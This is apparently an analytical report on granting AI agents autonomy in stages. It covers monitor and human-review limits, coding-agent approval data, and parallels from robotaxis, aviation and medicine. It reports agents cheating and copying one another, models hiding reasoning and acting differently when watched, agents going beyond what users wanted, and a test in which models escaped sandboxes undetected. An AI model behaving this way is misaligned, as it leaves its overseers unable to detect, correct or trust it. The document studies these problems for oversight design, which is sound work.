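An accurate record of an agent working alone can still mislead a company that puts it in a team. Suppose each of ten agents has a 1 per cent chance of cheating on a task when it works alone. If they never saw one another's work, about 1 per cent of the work would be dishonest. The chance that at least one of the ten cheats is about 9.6 per cent, so if the others always see the cheat and copy it, the share of dishonest work rises to about 9.6 per cent. All of it comes in bursts when the whole team cheats at once, so an auditor who sampled a week without a burst would find no cheating.

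A retailer whose refund agents handle separate claims and never read one another's work might see little contagion. To find out, it would have to test the agents in the arrangement it intends to use, and test them again if it later connected them.

### What rules ask of human overseers

If tests can't establish how an agent will behave, more depends on the people who oversee it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule an algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and often miss an algorithm's errors. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms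 seem safe to adopt and by shifting blame from the agency or vendor to the official overseeing the algorithm.

Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before a benefits agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. This is stricter than Laux's principle that an agency should justify its oversight, because the agency could not go ahead without the evidence.

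Much of the research Green relied on concerns people who receive a score or a recommendation, such as a judge with a risk assessment. Supervising an agent is harder in one respect, since a mistake could be in any of hundreds of steps. However, the incident with Mythos 5 shows that human review can work. The people who stopped that attack were reviewing one proposed change to one project, the developer knew the software, and another developer had warned that the code was malicious. The refund reviewer with 400 proposals to read has none of these advantages. Green's argument is a reason to reject rules that assume oversight will work, but it still allows for oversight that an agency has designed and tested.

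The volume of material also makes it hard to review tests afterward. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems, and found three incidents. Only while preparing material for METR did the company notice that it had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which a Claude model then reviewed. A person spending ten minutes on each flagged record would need roughly 770 working years.

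The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four known cases are too few to show how many others the search may have missed. A search that found only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Planting invented incidents among the records would give a better estimate, as planting wrong refunds does for human reviewers.

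### Monitors that read what agents do and write

Since people can read so little of this material, companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor may examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell from this evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

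Written reasoning is useful to a monitor because models have needed it to solve hard problems, but they now need it less. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the Institute's results, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The Institute has no figures on how often models do this unprompted.

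In another test, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures leave out refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16 per cent of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

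The sandbox test measures what a model can do on instruction with safeguards off, so it cannot show how often a deployed agent would try to do the same. The test matters for graduated autonomy because the expected loss depends on the share of failures that nobody catches. If that share rises from 15 to 45 per cent when a retailer upgrades its agent, each failure becomes three times as costly on average, and the new agent must fail no more than a third as often for the retailer to be no worse off. A monitor's test results on the old agent should not be assumed to hold for the new one.

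凤凰网 also reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, so their record under monitoring is weaker evidence of how they will behave without it. The Institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters all the more because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

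Someone also has to decide which monitors are good enough to rely on. UK AISI notes in its primer that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A retailer can check an AI monitor's verdict on a refund against the company's written policy, but a developer choosing between monitors for a new model has no such policy. The developer can test each monitor on staged misconduct, as the Institute did with its sandboxes, but only on the kinds that someone has thought of.

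## How users of coding agents loosen their supervision

Programmers have supervised AI agents in their daily work for longer than most people, and they can usually choose how closely to supervise them. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and downloads other people's code. In its cautious setting, it asks for the user's approval before taking such actions. Users can instead turn on automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking. The companies that make the agents can see how these choices change as users gain experience.

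### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from two sources. The first is the public interface that other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic could examine only single actions, such as a web search or a sent email, and could not link them into whole jobs. It also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anthropic could follow each session from start to finish, but Claude Code is a single product, used overwhelmingly for software.

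The main findings come from Claude Code. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
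| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so only a small minority of turns grew longer. Even the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

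Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic regards this as a useful form of oversight, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of its stops, and sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11 per cent.

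On the public interface, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds.

### Whether users still supervise

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action.

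Interruptions are an imperfect sign of supervision, however. As The Decoder pointed out, even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Users made 32 per cent of their interruptions to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and 17 per cent because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. If the first share also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct Claude or supply context in about 3 per cent of turns.

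The interruption rate per turn could also rise while users interrupt less often per action. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain 20. If the new user interrupts 5 per cent of turns and the experienced user 9 per cent, the new user steps in once every 100 actions and the experienced user about once every 220. The new user has also approved the actions one by one. Anthropic's article also reports automatic approval and interruptions as separate averages, so the people who approve everything may not be the people who interrupt.

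The rise in automatic approval could also occur without anyone changing their habits, because the users who reach 750 sessions are not typical newcomers. Anthropic counted only people who had joined since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when it published in February had averaged about five a day. Suppose a fifth of newcomers always approve everything automatically and the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40 per cent of those who do. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time.

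A coding agent's autonomy may depend more on who is using it than on what it is doing. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 per cent.

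Default settings also explain part of the loosening. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic accepts that some users were simply changing that setting to suit their preferences.

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it elsewhere. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code may not reveal a harmful action, such as a command that deletes data or exposes a password.

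However, 57 per cent of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Anthropic is probably right that many experienced users still supervise, but neither study shows that they catch as many problems by watching as they would through careful approval.

### The claim that models could handle more

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It notes that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Among its own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but warns that this figure is not directly comparable with turn length.

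The steady growth suggests that something besides new models, such as more ambitious tasks, lengthened the turns. It does not show that the longer turns went well. METR's estimate is for a 50 per cent success rate, so someone still needs to find the failures. Claude itself judged whether the staff's tasks had succeeded.

To establish an overhang, Anthropic would need to know how much harm goes unnoticed when users supervise less, which the study does not measure. It estimates that only 0.8 per cent of actions on the public interface were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of just under a million. Some reversible mistakes will also go uncorrected because nobody finds them.

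Anthropic sells the product it studied and benefits if customers delegate more. It published the study's limitations in detail, including some that weaken its conclusions, but privacy rules prevented even its researchers from reading the underlying conversations.

### Approving without reading

Users may also stop checking because they are tired of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of them. By August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

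A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, which is more informative, although plans give people more to disagree with.

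Anthropic's better evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which fits the laboratory findings on complacency. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people working on real projects may reject such commands more often.

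Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver some software and decided not to read anything. But 32 per cent said they watched an agent less after it had performed reliably, which is the reason graduated autonomy requires for loosening supervision.

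Users may repeatedly approve a coding agent's actions because they have evidence that it is reliable, out of habit, or because they face a deadline. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The same caution applies to Anthropic's description of the rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", since habit or deadlines could also contribute to that rise.

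Some users also set broad rules that remove the approval prompts. Anthropic found that 5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved automatic approval. Some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is without a count of the sessions that went well.

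### Software that answers the prompts

Toolmakers have responded by having another AI model answer the permission prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow low-risk actions such as reading files and editing the current project. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, reviews the rest. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect its decision. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews the actions that the first one flagged.

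In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action.

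The August experiment compared auto mode with testers who mostly were not careful. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 it missed, whereas they would have rejected about 16 if their failures had been independent of the classifier's. Adding a typical human reviewer would therefore have helped very little, at least with these commands.

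Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comes closer to measuring harm than the February study did, but it leaves out sessions the safety systems failed to flag. People who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work.

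Other companies report similarly few interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After these rejections, the agent found a safer method four times and asked the user three times. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the automated reviewer at the coding company Cursor blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and that about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted at least once.

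These counts measure convenience, and a reviewer that approved everything would score even better. In OpenAI's tests with invented cases, its reviewer stopped about 90 per cent of actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

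Automated review has also changed who decides to extend autonomy. In the February study, users had to turn automatic approval on. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Cursor's reviewer is also the default for new users. New users now start with a level of autonomy that earlier users granted only after some experience, and they rely on the company's evidence instead of their own.

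### Twice the output and less human review

Even when nobody approves an agent's actions, someone can still review the finished code before it goes into use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Other things changed at the company too, and the paper's main estimate attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

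The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise over the same period.

As He and colleagues conclude, these results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a developer reverses a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Counts of reversals therefore exclude defects that nobody has noticed, defects that developers fix in other ways, and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

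Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 30 are faulty, and its staff notice and reverse 20. The reversal rate is 2 per cent. Later it makes 2,000 a month, of which 80 are faulty, and its staff reverse 40. The rate is still 2 per cent, but unnoticed faults have risen from 10 to 40. A steady reversal rate is most reassuring when people check changes as carefully as before, and at this company they were reviewing less.

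People may review agents' code even less in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that 61 per cent of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and that agents alone had reviewed 59 per cent of the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

### Why other work may differ

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions on Anthropic's public interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic doubts that the pattern will carry over to other fields. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and review it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

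Changes to code are also unusually easy to undo. Auto mode lets Claude edit files in the current project without review, partly because programmers keep earlier versions. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. These conditions are already more common in programming than in most other work, but some programming mistakes, such as leaking a password, are irreversible.

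Letting a system run and stepping in when something goes wrong works only if somebody can spot the problem in time. A retailer that delays its automated refunds can still cancel an overpayment, but the delay doesn't help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses. The benefits agency has a harder problem, because no quick test can show that its system has misjudged a back injury, and the claimant may need the money before an appeal is over.

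## How cars, aircraft and doctors were given independence in stages

Unlike most of a coding agent's mistakes, a fatal crash or a botched operation can't be undone. Regulators and hospitals have still gradually let self-driving cars, twin-engine aircraft and trainee doctors work with less supervision. In each field, someone had to decide what evidence was enough, who should judge it and how to withdraw permission. These histories are the closest thing to a track record for granting autonomy in stages.

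### California's three permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a trained driver at the wheel, testing them with nobody at the wheel, and deploying them, which means offering them to the public. Under rules announced in April 2026, companies start by testing with a driver, move on to driverless testing and only then apply for deployment. Mishra (2026) reported that they must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy lorries.

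Few companies had reached the later stages by March 2025. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), 30 companies could test with a driver, six could test without one and three could deploy. Most permits for the later stages were also narrow. Mercedes-Benz could deploy its system only on certain highways, in daytime and at up to 40 miles per hour. Zoox could test without a driver only in Foster City and a small part of San Francisco. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, could operate at any hour, in any weather and at any speed, but only in the areas listed in its permit.

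A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a robotaxi company may carry passengers. When the DMV approved new areas for Waymo, the company still needed the commission's approval to serve San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

A 50,000-mile test provides very little evidence of a car's safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car as safe as those drivers would average 0.19 such crashes in 50,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous would average 0.94 and still have about a 39 per cent chance of finishing the test without one.

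The DMV therefore asks for more than mileage. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the deployment rules, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies must also submit data on crashes, hard braking and vehicles that got stuck, and certify that they are satisfied their cars are safe. The department may consult outside experts, and it approves an application only if the testing convinces it that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. But the company runs the tests and writes the safety case, so the DMV mostly judges evidence it did not gather.

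A company needs fresh approval before its cars use a new type of road, enter a new area, run at different hours or drive more than 15 miles per hour faster than before. For ordinary cars, approval requires at least another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. The list of changes that need approval does not include new software, so a company can rewrite much of its driving software without applying again, as long as the cars stay within the permit's limits.

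### What Waymo's record covers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company compares its crashes with the number it would expect if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same places. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
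|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |

Waymo had only three serious crashes, so luck may have played a part. But if its true rate meant an average of nine over this distance, the chance of three or fewer would be only about 2 per cent. Nine crashes would still be 84 per cent below the figure for human drivers.

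The apparent size of the difference depends on the human benchmark. Waymo uses crashes by human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, because federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Location matters even more. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 90 per cent below that of the city's human drivers, but it would be only 66 per cent below that of drivers in Phoenix, who crash much less.

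Some critics object that the average human driver is too low a standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that average drivers include distracted people in old cars, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, conducted with Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. That suggests old cars don't explain the result. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The average driver is a sensible benchmark for a government that wants to know whether robotaxis are making its roads safer now, but it is less useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful taxi driver.

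An independent study found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind usually reported to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers.

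The researchers could calculate these rates only because Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Its competitors don't, so nobody outside those companies knows how often their cars crash per mile. The institute's president said the federal reporting system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. California's new rules close part of this gap by requiring companies with a deployment permit to report their mileage every quarter.

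Waymo's cars have not yet been shown to kill fewer people than human drivers do, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to tell. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Their calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven almost that far, but in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one of its cars, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data*, an article on an Arizona news site. The robotaxi hardly seems to blame from that account, but the human death rate also includes people who died in crashes that were someone else's fault. The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both.

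Waymo's figures also combine every version of its software. The company replies that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the data by version would leave too little for each. Both points are fair, but the combined figures can't show whether the latest version is better or worse than the one before.

### When permission shrinks

The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to support one. The company began running robotaxis on California's freeways in November 2025. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that it stopped in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. Waymo recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to the same article. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone. *Waymo suspends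 all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV acted on near misses, which are common enough to reveal a problem before anyone dies. It withdrew only the part of Waymo's permission that the incidents called into question, and Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets. Under the same rules, the DMV could also have reduced the fleet's size or hours, or required a human in each car again. The DMV must lift a restriction once the company shows that it has dealt with the cause.

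That last step is difficult to judge. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Federal investigators have a similar doubt about a software update Waymo made in late 2025 because its cars sometimes passed school buses with flashing red lights. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the company said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

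In one of these incidents, a person made the mistake. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Developers want an uncertain agent to stop and ask, as this car did, but asking helps only if the person who answers can see the situation properly.

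### How Cruise lost its permit

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless car and fled. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. It hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and failed to detect that she was underneath, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

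On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, though the company could still test with a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two main reasons: the department had concluded that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The alleged misrepresentation, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023), was that Cruise had at first shown officials only the part of the video before the dragging, but Cruise denied this.

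Cruise published a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired, which found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on the morning after the crash. Staff played or tried to play the whole video in the meetings, but internet problems probably disrupted it in three of them, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. They blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials and a fixation on correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the crash.

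The law professor Bryant Walker Smith was less forgiving in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024). He notes that Cruise and General Motors were both clients of the firm, and argues that whatever happened in the meetings with officials, Cruise knowingly left the public with a false account. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to the federal safety regulator to influence an investigation. Its written account of the crash left out the dragging, and it did not correct the omission in a further report ten days after the crash. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

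A single unusual crash, started by a human driver, is weak evidence of how often Cruise's cars failed. The dispute over whether Cruise had been candid did more damage to the case for letting its cars drive. The DMV depends on companies for most of what it knows about their cars, so once it doubts that a company reports its failures, it must also doubt the company's good results. This is why the rules let the DMV suspend a company immediately for misrepresenting safety information, even without finding that its cars are dangerous.

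In this episode, two regulators also reached different decisions from similar evidence. In August 2023, the utilities commission had allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand greatly in San Francisco, although the city had asked it to set safety requirements first (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

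Smith objected to reports that Cruise wanted to "rebuild" trust, because the word implies that Cruise had once earned that trust. He would ask instead what Cruise must do to become trustworthy.

### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

From 1953, American rules required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. The piston engines of the time failed often, and a crew that had lost one needed to land before losing the other. Jet engines were much more reliable, but by the 1980s the rule was still forcing twin-engine jets to take long detours across the Atlantic or leave the route to aircraft with three or four engines.

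The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relaxed the limit in steps. In 1985 it began allowing approved airlines to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 up to 180. The arrangement became known as ETOPS, for extended-range twin-engine operations. The FAA approved each combination of aircraft and engine separately from the airlines that flew it. To qualify for 120 minutes, a combination could have no more than about one in-flight engine shutdown per 20,000 engine hours across the whole fleet. For 180 minutes, the limit was about one per 50,000 hours. Airlines also needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before they could fly up to 180.

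The arithmetic explains why the FAA could extend the time and reduce the risk at once. Let *r* be the chance that an engine shuts down in any hour, *T* the length of the flight in hours and *D* the time needed to reach an airport on the remaining engine. If shutdowns are independent, the chance that one engine fails during the flight and the other fails on the way to the airport is approximately

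2*rT* × *rD* = 2*r*²*TD*

For a seven-hour flight, this risk is about one in 14 million at the 120-minute standard and about one in 60 million at the 180-minute standard. The risk is about a quarter as high at the 180-minute standard, even though the diversion is 50% longer, because the shutdown rate is lower and the calculation squares it.

The FAA measured shutdowns of one engine because no airline could have flown enough to show that it would lose both only once in 60 million flights. Single shutdowns are much more common and seldom hurt anyone. A fleet at the 180-minute limit would have about five in every 250,000 engine hours, enough for engineers to estimate a rate and investigate each cause.

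The weak point in relying on engine shutdown rates is the assumption that engines fail independently. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. A low shutdown rate doesn't protect against a mistake repeated on every engine, so ETOPS rules restrict airlines from having the same mechanic do the same work on both engines. An AI agent and the model that checks it may also share a flaw, and so may not fail independently.

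Regulators have also disagreed about whether tests can replace a service record. The FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes as it entered service in 1995, based on its design and extensive tests that included 1,000 simulated airline flights. European authorities started it at 120 minutes and wanted a year of trouble-free service before allowing 180. The 777 went on to fly long ocean routes safely, which supports the FAA's decision about that aircraft but is only weak evidence for skipping the year in general.

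### The Boeing 737 MAX

ETOPS worked because the FAA could check a simple number, whereas the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX involved a change that was much harder to see.

The FAA has never had enough staff to inspect every detail of a new airliner, and has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work on its behalf. Under a scheme that took full effect in 2009, Boeing paid and managed its own unit of these employees, who assessed whether designs met the FAA's rules.

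The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS acted on a reading from one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The pilots' manuals did not describe the software. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after the same failure in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

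The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. In its 2020 report, a committee of the US House of Representatives accused Boeing of concealing information and the FAA of failing in its oversight. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of respondents, all Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, said they had felt undue pressure.

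Delegation can be reasonable, since the company that designs an aircraft knows it best and other airliners that passed through similar arrangements have flown safely. With the MAX, delegation went too far when the FAA lost the knowledge it needed to notice that something important had changed. The change was easier to miss because Boeing had the MAX certified as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967, so much of the scrutiny went to what Boeing presented as different. A developer that describes a new AI model as an update to a trusted one gives its overseers a similar reason to look less closely.

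The FAA was also slow to withdraw permission. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots about the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded its MAX fleet within a day, and the FAA followed on the third day. The aircraft did not return to American service until late 2020.

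The FAA then applied graduated autonomy to Boeing itself. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it returned part of that job to Boeing, with company and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare its own inspections with Boeing's.

### Trainee doctors

Hospitals have long let trainees do more as they learn, but often based this on how long they had been there. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed dividing a doctor's work into entrustable professional activities. Each is a task, such as managing an uncomplicated birth or passing responsibility for patients to the next shift, that supervisors can hand over once a trainee is competent to do it alone. A trainee might work alone on one task while still needing a supervisor in the room for another.

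Ten Cate described five levels of supervision. The last column of the table applies them to the refund agent.

| Level | What the trainee may do | A refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe, without doing the task | Proposes refunds that nobody pays, for comparison with employees' decisions |
| 2 | Do the task with a supervisor in the room | Waits for an employee to approve each refund |
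| 3 | Do it with a supervisor quickly available | Pays refunds, and refers doubtful ones to an employee on duty |
| 4 | Do it unsupervised | Pays refunds, with audits and complaints as the only checks |
| 5 | Supervise others doing it | Reviews the refunds of other agents |

In medicine, trainees may supervise others (level 5 on the entrustment scale) only after they can do the task alone. Companies that use AI to monitor AI often skip that step and use a new model as a reviewer as soon as it passes some tests.

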